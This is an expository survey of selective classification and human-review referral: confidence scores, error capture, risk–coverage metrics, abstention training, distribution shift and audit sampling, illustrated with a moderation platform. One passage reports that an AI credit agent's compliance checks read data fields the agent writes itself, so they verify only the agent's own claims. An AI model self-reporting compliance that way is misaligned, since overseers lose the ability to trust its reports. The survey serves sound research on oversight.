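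The study's AUROC for confidence, 0.53, is equally hard to interpret. As Rahgozar and Mortezaagha describe the calculation, high confidence always counts as a sign that a paper is relevant, even when the model was confident that the paper should be excluded. The figure therefore does not show whether confident decisions were more often right.

### Rules that need judgment

Before a system can flag a decision as uncertain, someone has to decide whether applying the rule requires judgment. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment. If a simple program also handles that question, it may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict and refer no cases to a person.

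In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. Rhodes asked four language models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) to judge whether each of 832 conditions from six collections was decidable. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

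Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.99 on obvious cases. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. GPT-4o called 41 of these conditions decidable and Llama called 145. Choosing the cautious model would not solve the problem, because GPT-4o was not cautious on the 73 conditions in a rule-set for an AI agent that handles credit. Of the conditions there that needed judgment, it called 71% decidable, compared with 1% in the regulations. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as one that records a customer's consent. But the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it would check only what the agent had claimed.

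Agreement among all four models worked well as a filter for the regulations. They unanimously called 33 conditions decidable and were right about 97% of them, but these were only 21% of the decidable conditions. On the agent's rules, they agreed on 41 conditions and were wrong about 7. A unanimous vote is strong evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

The reference labels for the regulations came from another language model, so Rhodes repeated the test on 53 whole FINRA rules that a person had sorted into decidable, in between, and requiring judgment. With the middle group left out, the models unanimously called two rules decidable, and both were, out of 20 decidable rules in total. If unanimous votes were right only half the time, two out of two would still happen in a quarter of such tests. Leaving out the middle group also removed the rules that would be hardest for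 a referral system.

Rhodes considered whether the models needed better instructions. A longer prompt with a decision procedure and eight worked examples reduced the share of disputed conditions in the AI Act from 65% to 34%. But the models were right on 57.7% of the 71 conditions from both regulatory sources that became unanimous, while calling all 71 decidable would have been right on 74.6%. Replacing the eight examples with eight other correct ones raised the accuracy of the new agreement to 75.9%. If models start to agree after a prompt change, an operator therefore cannot assume that the new agreement is better founded.

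Rhodes also tried writing a program for each condition and keeping it if its results matched those of a language-model judge on new cases. Programs that matched the judge during development continued to match it, but matching was hardly related to whether the condition was decidable. Rhodes instead proposes testing what the program does. The program must read only fields that the agent cannot write, respond when those fields change, and give the same result when the record is reworded. On the agent's rules, this method approved 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Its error rate was hardly lower than that of a unanimous vote, and it approved half as many conditions.

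These results come from older models, and most of the evidence on over-confident automation rests on 24 judgment conditions from one agent. But they do show that we cannot tell from a model's confidence in its answer whether the question was suitable for a model or a program. Rhodes goes too far in arguing that every escalation scheme assumes models can make this distinction. An operator can check the decision to escalate against human judgments.

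### Escalation with guaranteed agreement

*Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi, does this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. People often use such judges to save the cost of human ratings, and want them to agree with the ratings people would have given. The operator chooses a minimum rate of agreement, such as 80%, and the system keeps only the comparisons where the judge is confident enough to meet that rate.

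The method measures confidence by having the model imitate several annotators. Each version of the prompt contains examples of different people's preferences, and the confidence score depends on how strongly the simulated annotators agree. The method then sets the confidence threshold from a small set of comparisons judged by real people, using the same sequence of tests as Learn then Test. This ensures, with a chosen probability, that the model's rate of agreement with people on the comparisons it accepts is at least the target.

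If the first judge is not confident enough, the comparison goes to a stronger and more expensive model, which has its own confidence threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. On part of a collection of user-rated conversations, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement on the same data.

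The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is uninformative, though few thresholds then pass and most cases go to people. It also holds if the simulated annotators are poor imitations, because only the real human judgments set the threshold. Like the conformal guarantees, however, it lapses when the rule changes, so a platform that rewrites its policy has to collect new human judgments before the guarantee applies again.

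Agreement with people is also different from being right. If a platform accepts 800 of 1,000 decisions at 80% agreement, up to 160 of them may differ from the human judgment. Some of these could be mistakes, and others could be cases on which two people would have disagreed. The total doesn't show how many are mistakes, and only mistakes are a reason to refer more cases.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

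Researchers also try to train models to abstain, mostly in question answering. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and referring them to a person does not help because the person cannot answer them either. But a borderline post will either stay online or come down even if the model abstains, so somebody has to decide. A model that reliably declines unanswerable questions may still be poor at recognizing the posts it is about to misclassify.

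Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Developers who select models by their scores on such tests will favour those that always answer.

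They propose stating a required confidence t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6. This is Chow's rule again, with a review cost of 1 − t. It removes the incentive to guess, but a model still has to estimate p accurately to benefit from it.

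AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models decline to answer. It combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and similar defects. In tests of 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. This may be because such training rewards final answers to problems that always have one. The results cover models from 2025 and earlier and concern defective questions, so they are only indirect evidence about referral in classification.

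A reward for abstaining can also apply while a model is still working on an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for stopping. They trained a small network to estimate the chance of a correct final answer from the model's internal state after each token. The system stops when the estimate falls below r. On difficult mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it answered only the most promising 10%, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 34% for earlier methods.

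Most of the benefit in that setting comes from monitoring a long solution as it develops, and a moderation model that answers with a single digit produces no intermediate steps to monitor. The fixed reward is also an average over everything that might happen after the model stops. If the next step is human review, the value of stopping depends on how likely the reviewer is to be right on that case, which learning-to-defer methods estimate.

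Referral can also be one of a language model's labels. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small language model to answer yes, no or "to be decided", and reported 82.6% accuracy on 44,597 test cases. The third label marks inputs that provide too little evidence for a decision. The model may well misclassify other inputs that contain all the evidence a person would need, so the system also needs a confidence threshold for its yes and no answers.

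*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) explicitly separates the two kinds of doubt. The system it describes checks scientific claims and can label each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", or abstain from labeling it. If a claim is about children and all the studies are about adults, "not enough information" may be the correct label, and a system can assign it with high confidence.

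Their confidence score does not fully reflect this distinction. The system breaks a claim into conditions and estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. Its confidence is the largest difference between support and contradiction among the essential conditions. If the evidence addresses none of them, support and contradiction are both low, so confidence is low and the system withholds the label "not enough information", even though these are the cases where that label is most clearly right. If the evidence strongly supports one essential condition but does not address another, the label is the same but the confidence is high.

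## How many of the errors fall inside the review region

Error capture is the share of the classifier's errors that fall inside the review region. Review yield is the share of referred cases that the classifier would have got wrong. In the running example, the classifier would get 800 of 10,000 posts wrong, and 500 of those errors are among the 2,000 posts the platform refers. Error capture is therefore 500/800, or 62.5%, and review yield is 500/2,000, or 25%.

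If the platform chose 2,000 posts at random, it would capture 20% of the errors with a yield of 8%. A perfect ranking would capture all 800 errors, but the yield would be only 40%, because the other 1,200 posts reviewed would have been classified correctly.

### How capture and yield are related

Each measure can be calculated from the other:

error capture = review yield × share referred / error rate

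In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.08 = 0.625. A low yield may therefore just mean that the classifier makes few errors. Smits' decision tree flagged 10.8% of mammography cases and captured about half of the errors, with a yield of only 7%. GPT-4o mini, with the combined signals from *LLM Performance Predictors*, captured 70% of its errors with a yield of 71%. Yet each found between four and five times as many errors as the same number of random reviews would have.

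Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, call the yield "review efficiency" and show how it affects accuracy when reviewers make no mistakes:

accuracy after review = classifier's accuracy + share referred × review yield

For the platform, this gives 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.97. They used such measures to compare two ways of choosing comments for moderators. One, a common practice, is to send the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other is to send those with scores closest to 0.5. The second did better across several types of model and a range of review capacities. A comment with a toxicity score of 0.99 is usually a violation that the classifier has already labelled correctly, so a moderator who checks it mostly confirms the label. Sending the highest-scoring comments still makes sense if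 the platform's aim is to have a person approve every removal rather than to find errors.

An average yield can also make the last reviews look more useful than they are. Suppose the 1,000 least confident posts contain 350 errors and the next 1,000 contain 150. The average yield is 25%, but the yield for the second thousand is 15%. If an error costs five times as much as a review, reviewing saves money only when the yield is above 20%, so the platform should stop after the first thousand.

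### The risk–coverage curve

Capture and yield describe a system at one referral rate, while a risk–coverage curve shows its selective risk at every coverage. The platform's selective risk is 8% at full coverage and 3.75% at 80% coverage. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 92% coverage, because the classifier is right on 92% of posts, and then rise to 8% as the system accepted the errors.

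Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores by AURC, the area under this curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted cases, so a single error raises it sharply when few cases are accepted. If the only error among ten decisions is the most confident one, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one case, 50% when it accepts two, and 10% when it accepts all ten. This error adds 0.293 to the area, while an error in the least confident decision would add 0.010.

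They propose dividing by all cases instead, and call the result generalized risk. The platform leaves 300 errors undetected among 10,000 posts, so its generalized risk is 3%. This measure is directly related to error capture:

generalized risk = (1 − error capture) × error rate

For a given classifier, the score with the lower generalized risk is therefore the one that captures more errors. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all cases that end up as undetected errors. If the classifier's accuracy is a,

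AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For the platform's classifier, AUGRC would be 0.040 with random scores and 0.0032 with a perfect ranking.

The earlier example of ten cases with two errors shows the difference between the two areas. The table ranks the cases starting with the most confident decision and adds up the areas case by case.

| Measure | Errors ranked first and last | Errors ranked fifth and sixth |
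|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues with 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking on five of them. On photographs in ten classes, Deep Gamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than entropy averaged over dropout passes, yet entropy scored better on AURC. This was because of a handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label. AURC can therefore penalise a system heavily for annotators' mistakes, and small differences between scores in the earlier benchmark may not be meaningful.

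With either area, the operator still has to check the curve at its own referral rate. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing methods, not for choosing a threshold. In the example of ten cases, the second ranking is better if the system accepts four cases, but the first is better if it accepts nine, because only one of the nine is then an error instead of two.

### Why real systems miss errors

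*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a system falls short of perfect ranking. The gap at a given coverage is the accuracy that a perfect ranking would achieve among accepted cases, minus the accuracy the system achieves. For the platform at 80% coverage, it is 100% − 96.25%, or 3.75 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to five causes:

- noise, where the input does not determine the label
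- limits of the model, which may be too simple for the task
- ranking error, where the confidence score puts cases in the wrong order
- sampling noise, because the test set is finite
- imperfect training and changes in the inputs

A perfect ranking puts every error below every correct decision, which is usually impossible even with an ideal confidence score. Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of error on each of 2,000 posts and a 2.5% chance on each of the other 8,000. The two groups contain about 800 errors. With the best possible score, the platform would refer the 2,000 risky posts and capture about 600 errors. It would miss the other 200 because nothing in the remaining 8,000 posts shows which ones the classifier got wrong. The platform currently captures 500, so a better score could find at most 100 more. Ranking error therefore accounts for 1.25 points of the gap, and noise and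 the limits of the model account for 2.5 points. To reduce the 2.5 points, the platform needs a more accurate classifier or more information about each post.

The paper also gives a formula in which the five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, but the term for the model's limits has a flaw. It should compare the classifier's chance of being right with the accuracy of the best possible classifier, but it uses the probability of one particular class instead. Suppose every post has a 10% chance of being a threat and a classifier calls them all threats, so it is right on 10% of posts. A perfect ranking would therefore be 100% accurate at 10% coverage, which makes the gap 90 points, but the published terms add up to only 10.

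Correcting the formula restores the upper limit. But noise and model limits among the accepted posts then account for the entire selective risk, so the term for ranking error counts some errors twice. The five terms are useful as a list of causes, but an operator cannot use them to work out how much of the gap comes from each.

The experiments support the list. The gap was larger for images on which human annotators disagreed more, and smaller for larger networks. On photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks reduced it most. However, the paper calculates the total gap as the system's AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, and Traub and colleagues note that this difference still depends on the classifier's accuracy. Ensembles are often more accurate than single networks, so better ranking may not explain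 the whole reduction.

An operator can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model ranks held-out cases better than the confidence score does, the score is missing usable information. Yu and colleagues' model of errors in river temperature predictions ranked held-out cases only slightly better than the confidence score did, and choosing referrals with it cost more than using Chow's rule.

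Estimates of error capture are noisier than the size of the test set suggests, because they are based only on the errors. A sample of 1,000 posts contains about 80 errors. If 50 of them fall in the review region, the estimate is 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. The workload is uncertain too. A threshold that refers exactly 20% of 1,000 held-out posts will typically refer between 18.7% and 21.3% of future posts, even if the mix of posts stays the same.

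### Choosing pixels in retinal images

Segmentation software classifies every pixel of an image. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and tested two measures of uncertainty for choosing which pixels to refer to a reviewer. The first was disagreement between 30 dropout passes, and the second was disagreement between predictions for six rotated or flipped versions of the image.

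Maganti combined each measure with three referral rules. The simplest uses one uncertainty threshold for all images. Another refers the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image. The third multiplies a pixel's uncertainty by 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the pixel belongs to a vessel. If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, the result is 0.048 for one with p = 0.52 and 0.008 for one with p = 0.92, so the first goes to a reviewer sooner.

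The study reports an "error reduction", which is the relative fall in the error rate among accepted pixels. This is not error capture. In the running example, the error rate falls from 8% to 3.75%, a reduction of 53%, while the platform captures 62.5% of the errors. The conversion is

error capture = 1 − (1 − error reduction) × coverage

The table gives capture and yield calculated from the study's error rates.

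| Uncertainty from | Referral rule | Pixels referred | Error capture | Review yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One threshold | 33.4% | 51% | 10% |
| Dropout | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 57% | 15% |
| Dropout | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 10.9% | 54% | 33% |
| Rotations and flips | One threshold | 13.2% | 61% | 30% |
| Rotations and flips | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 85% | 22% |
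| Rotations and flips | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 12.1% | 60% | 32% |

These systems refer different numbers of pixels, so the capture column alone does not show which is best. Maganti also compared some of them at a fixed budget of 10% of pixels. Dropout reduced errors by 14.7% with a single threshold and by 38.6% with weighting, while rotations and flips with weighting reduced them by 43.2%. These reductions correspond to capturing about 23%, 45% and 49% of the errors. Changing only the referral rule nearly doubled the number of errors that dropout found.

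Maganti concludes that the rule matters as much as the measure of uncertainty, but there is a simpler explanation for the improvement. Disagreement is low when all 30 passes give a probability near 0.5, even though such a pixel is very likely to be wrong. Weighting takes the probability itself into account. Maganti did not test a rule that ignores disagreement and refers the pixels with probabilities closest to 0.5, so we don't know whether the 30 passes helped.

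The study's figures also conflict. With rotations, flips and one threshold, the main results imply that referring 13.2% of pixels captures 61% of errors, but the comparison at fixed budgets implies that referring 20% captures only 56%. Both can't be true if the ranking and images are the same, because the larger region would contain the smaller one. The AUROC for 30 dropout passes also differs, from 0.722 in the main results to 0.838 in another test. Rotations and flips reach 0.881, so their advantage over dropout may be much smaller than Maganti claims.

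The test set had only 20 images, and nobody reviewed the pixels. Each image had 512 × 512 pixels, so a 10% review budget means about 26,000 pixels per image. A clinician would have to review whole regions or images instead, and the capture rates for single pixels may not apply to those.

### Forcing decisions on wildlife photographs

Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues (2026), in *Resolve, Clear, or Defer*, tested what happens when a system has to decide the cases it would have referred. Wildlife cameras produce many thousands of images, and detection software marks anything that might be an animal. A person then labels up to 800 of these detections in batches of 50. After each batch, the system compares each remaining detection with the labelled ones most similar to it. If more than two thirds of these agree on a species, and the detection is similar enough to known examples, the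 system assigns it that species. It discards the detection if more than two thirds are background, and defers all the others.

At the end of the process, the researchers either left the deferred detections for a person or made the system decide them all. The table gives averages over five runs on two image collections.

| | ENA24, with deferral | ENA24, forced | LoTE-Animal, with deferral | LoTE-Animal, forced |
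|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions that were wrong | 7.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Animals discarded as background | 2.3% | 7.3% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Animals given the right species automatically | 74.1% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 81.6% |

On ENA24, the system deferred about 14% of the unlabelled detections, and these contained about 57% of the errors it made when it decided every case. On LoTE-Animal, it deferred 18%, which contained about 53% of the errors. The review yield was between 55% and 59%, so a reviewer would have corrected more than half of the system's forced decisions on the deferred cases.

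Deferral was particularly useful for preventing wrongful discards of animals, avoiding about 69% of them on ENA24 and 55% on LoTE-Animal. These errors are harder to repair than a wrong species name, because a biologist reviewing the identified animals will never see a discarded one. Even with deferral, the system discarded more than 200 of roughly 9,600 animals in ENA24.

The researchers compared their method with a simpler vote among neighbours, using the same labelled examples. On ENA24, the simpler method left 33% of detections for people, including those already labelled, compared with 20% for the new method. The comparison omits the overall rate of wrong automatic decisions, so it shows that the new method saves work but not that it misses fewer errors. All these tests used the collection's existing labels in place of a human expert and treated them as certain and correct.

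### When a stricter threshold makes the error rate worse

Raising the minimum confidence never reduces error capture, because the larger review region contains every case in the smaller one. But it can increase selective risk. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 posts the platform accepts have confidence above 0.99 and include 100 errors, perhaps because some of these posts contain coded threats. The other 6,000 include 200 errors. If the platform raises its minimum to 0.99, selective risk rises from 3.75% to 5%, and reviewers receive another 6,000 posts.

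*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that selective accuracy, the accuracy on cases above the confidence threshold, never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the cases between any two thresholds are no more accurate on average than the cases above the higher one. This is because removing a group of cases lowers the average accuracy of the rest only if the group was more accurate than the rest. An operator can check the condition by dividing held-out cases into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

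To explain why the condition fails, Doku distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data, such as a new user with no history, from that due to missing context, such as a change in a user's taste. He tested this explanation on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted ratings and withheld its least certain predictions. In most tests, its confidence was based on how many past ratings it had for the user or film. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of the remaining predictions, in rating points.

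| Test and source of confidence | Nothing withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, chosen at random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings, agreement of five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Measuring confidence by the number of past ratings worked for new users. For later ratings, it helped slightly at first, but withholding a quarter of predictions left a larger error on the rest than withholding none. Predictions for a user with a long history get high confidence even if the history is out of date. Agreement among five models was a better measure of confidence. These differences are small, and Doku reports no confidence intervals for them, so they illustrate the argument but don't establish how common the problem is.

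Doku also argues against training a classifier to find exceptional cases, which he defines as the 5% of predictions with the largest errors. His classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. He attributes the drop to changes in the data, but some of it may be overfitting, since classifiers usually do better on their training data. In another of his tests, predicted errors were also a better guide than the number of ratings. Withholding the quarter of later ratings with the highest predicted errors reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.016.

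A system can meet Doku's condition and still be of little use. In his test on 10,000 hospital stays, a model assigned patients to care pathways with 34.8% accuracy. Its accuracy rose steadily with confidence, as the condition requires. When the system accepted only the most confident 23% of cases, it was right on 64.3% of them. The other 77% contained about 87% of the errors, but referring 77% of cases at random would have caught about 77% of the errors. To reach 93% accuracy on the cases it accepted, the system had to refer 97% of all cases.

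### Gains on average, losses for some groups

The overall error capture can hide a group for which referral does not work. Suppose 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 posts are in a regional dialect, and the classifier treats a harmless dialect phrase as strong evidence of a threat, so on these posts it is often most confident when it is wrong. These figures are invented, but they add up to the totals in the running example.

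| | Dialect posts | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors without referral | 200 (20%) | 600 (6.7%) | 800 (8%) |
| Posts referred | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Errors captured | 20 (10%) | 480 (80%) | 500 (62.5%) |
| Selective risk | 22.5% | 1.7% | 3.75% |

The platform refers a fifth of the posts in each group, so it would not notice a problem from its workload. Among the posts that the classifier still decides, referral raises the error rate for dialect posts and cuts it by three quarters for other posts. The error rate for dialect posts was three times that for other posts before referral, and is more than thirteen times as high among automatic decisions.

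*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites Jones and colleagues (2021) for a related risk, that selective classifiers may refer some groups disproportionately and widen existing disparities. Whether more referrals help or harm a group depends on what happens after the referral. A careful review may correct a mistake, but a loan applicant who waits three weeks for one is worse off than an applicant who is approved immediately. The paper also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse not to decide the cases of people it would rather not serve.

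It recommends reporting the causes of the gap separately for sensitive groups, checking confidence scores for misleading correlations, and documenting what happens to referred cases. For the platform, the most useful figures would be error capture and selective risk for each group. The table shows that equal referral rates are not enough. Referring more dialect posts would not help much if the platform still chose them by the same confidence score, because within that group, choosing by the score catches fewer errors than choosing at random. The platform needs a different score or a better classifier.

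### Auditing the decisions nobody reviews

Once a system is in use, reviewers find errors only among the cases it refers to them. The platform knows that its reviewers corrected 500 mistakes. To calculate error capture, it also needs to know how many mistakes remain among the accepted posts, 300 in this example, and it can estimate that number only by having people check some of those posts.

The sample has to be random, because auditors who check only accepted posts just above the threshold will miss the errors the classifier is most confident about. Maganti gives the example of thin blood vessels that the software confidently labels as background. No rule based on the software's uncertainty will refer those pixels, however large the review budget is.

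A clean audit is weaker evidence than it may seem. If auditors check 300 accepted posts and find no errors, the highest error rate r that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 1%. With 8,000 automatic decisions a day, this would allow about 80 undetected errors. A quick approximation for any audit without errors is 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

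With the platform's real selective risk of 3.75%, an audit of 300 posts would find about 11 errors. The 95% confidence interval for selective risk would then run from about 1.8% to 6.5%, or roughly 150 to 520 undetected errors a day. Error capture could therefore be from about half to just over three quarters. Estimating selective risk to within one percentage point requires auditing about 1,400 posts.

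Even the smaller audit might reveal the problem with dialect posts. About 30 of the 300 posts would be in the dialect, and about 7 of those would be misclassified, compared with 4 or 5 of the other 270. A platform that already suspects a problem can audit more posts from that group, as long as it gives each one less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

Auditors' mistakes matter most when the classifier is accurate. If auditors misjudge 2% of the posts they check, a classifier with no errors would appear to have an error rate of 2%. A second person should therefore check each apparent error before the platform counts it. This removes most false alarms but does not catch errors the first auditor missed, so another auditor should also check some of the posts in which the first found no error.

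## Shifted, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A review region chosen from last year's posts may miss most of this year's errors. The new posts may be unlike anything in the training data, the rule may have changed, or someone may be writing posts to deceive the classifier. Random audits will reveal such errors eventually, but by then the platform will have acted on many of them.

### Confidence far from the training data

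Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network, a common kind of neural network, can assign almost full confidence to its predictions on inputs unlike any in its training data. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

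Suppose someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number α. The input moves along a straight line, which eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and any other has the form

a + bα

where b is positive for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have logits with identical slopes. The gap therefore grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1. With two classes, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the top probability is 0.82 at α = 1 and 0.998 at α = 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the second figure to 0.95, but the probability is back at 0.996 by α = 20. Whatever minimum confidence the operator sets below 1, some of these inputs will exceed it.

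The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour within the permitted range. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test images and 0.80 on the house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary images would also accept 78% of the house numbers, all of which would be mislabelled.

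To fix this, the researchers trained the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for images of noise, including some altered to make it as confident as possible. The share of house numbers accepted fell to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, the share stayed at 71% for photographs of objects from 100 other classes. The training had made the network less confident about images with an unusual overall structure, but the network still did not detect when an ordinary photograph showed an unfamiliar object.

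### Which scores notice which change

Sometimes familiar inputs just become more or less frequent. The classifier's probabilities stay accurate if identically worded posts are threats as often as before, but not if threats themselves become more common. Suppose they rise from 2% to 10% of posts, while threats and permitted posts each look the same as before. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that any given post is a threat increase by a factor of

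(0.10/0.90) / (0.02/0.98) = 5.4

A post with a stated probability of 0.04 should now have a probability of 0.18. With the earlier lower threshold of 0.05, the platform would clear the post even though a person should see it. The post is the same, so its confidence score and its distance from the training data have not changed.

Inputs can belong to a known class but look different from the training examples. Heng and Soh give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that then receives paintings of cats. Other inputs belong to no known class, such as a species that a wildlife classifier was not trained on. When a platform rewrites its rule, the inputs stay the same but some correct labels change.

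| Change | Top probability or margin | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs become more or less frequent | Same score for each input | Same score for each input |
| Known class with a new appearance | Sometimes signals doubt | Signals doubt if the features change |
| No known class | Sometimes signals doubt | Signals doubt if the features differ |
| Labels change their meaning | Same score for each input | Same score for each input |

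An operator can detect a change in frequency by comparing this week's inputs as a group with last year's. To detect a change in meaning, the operator needs new labels or someone to tell them that the rule has changed. Researchers use inconsistent terms for these changes. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses "label shift" for inputs of unknown classes, whereas *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a change in the labelling rule.

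### Experiments under shift

Liang and colleagues tested confidence scores on EVA, an image classifier that correctly sorts about 89% of ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. They mixed 50,000 ordinary photographs with either corrupted versions of them or 17,256 photographs of objects from other classes. The table shows the percentage selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The figures in brackets are averages over coverage of up to 10%, where the system decides only its most confident cases.

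| Score | Ordinary images | With corrupted images | With unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 (0.16) | 4.77 (0.24) | 11.7 (1.04) |
| Top probability | 3.38 (3.20) | 5.93 (4.52) | 12.6 (13.1) |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.58 (0.99) | 6.78 (1.22) | 10.8 (1.18) |
| Energy | 6.90 (8.13) | 11.1 (12.8) | 18.1 (27.3) |

The energy score combines all the logits into one number and was designed to detect unknown classes, but it performed worst in every column. When the inputs included unknown classes, an operator who accepted only the very few cases with the highest top probability would still have had an error rate of about 13%. Using the logit margin instead would have reduced this to about 1%.

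The logit margin's advantage did not extend to the study's two natural shifts. When the test set also included photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the average risk was 10.0% with the margin and 10.1% with the top probability. For product reviews by new users, it was 14.2% and 14.0%. Liang and colleagues measured the rankings directly on the shifted data and left the choice of threshold to future work, so their results do not show whether a threshold set before the shift would still give the intended error rate.

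In other experiments, the ranking itself got worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* examined simulated data that the researchers rotated, sheared or moved, and tissue slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that interpret satellite images. The gap between a model's average selective risk and the best possible for its accuracy rose from 0.038 on clean data to 0.187 under shift. Lower accuracy may explain part of this increase, since Traub and colleagues showed that the measure depends on accuracy. But the study also counted confident errors directly, and those it linked to drift under the shift made up 9.9% of test samples, averaged over 15 networks. The share was 14% for networks first trained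 on satellite data and 6% for those first trained on ordinary photographs, so earlier training on satellite data did not prevent the problem.

Confidence may also not fall when an input contains less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave the language model Gemini a third of the usual frames from each video. Its confidence changed only modestly, although its more confident answers were still more accurate than its less confident ones. A moderation system that receives a shortened video could be overconfident about a scene it has not seen.

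Abstention sometimes works well under shift. Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in reject option, on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on data that included capitals. It referred 46% of the test cases, compared with 21% of ordinary letters, and had an error rate of 0.8%.

### Repairing the review region

A separate novelty detector can refer inputs unlike the training data before the classifier labels them. Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector would leave some errors. Suppose a wildlife classifier receives 100 images of unknown species and 900 of known species, and it gets 90 of the known ones wrong. A perfect detector would refer all 100 images of unknown species, but the classifier would still be wrong on 10% of the rest. The system therefore needs a confidence score as well as a novelty detector.

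Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also flag some ordinary ones. If 200 of a platform's 10,000 daily posts are unfamiliar, and a detector finds 80% of them while flagging 5% of the others, reviewers receive 160 unfamiliar posts and 490 ordinary ones. The classifier would have labeled some of the 160 correctly anyway. The detector is worthwhile only if the classifier's errors on the rest are serious enough to justify 650 reviews a day.

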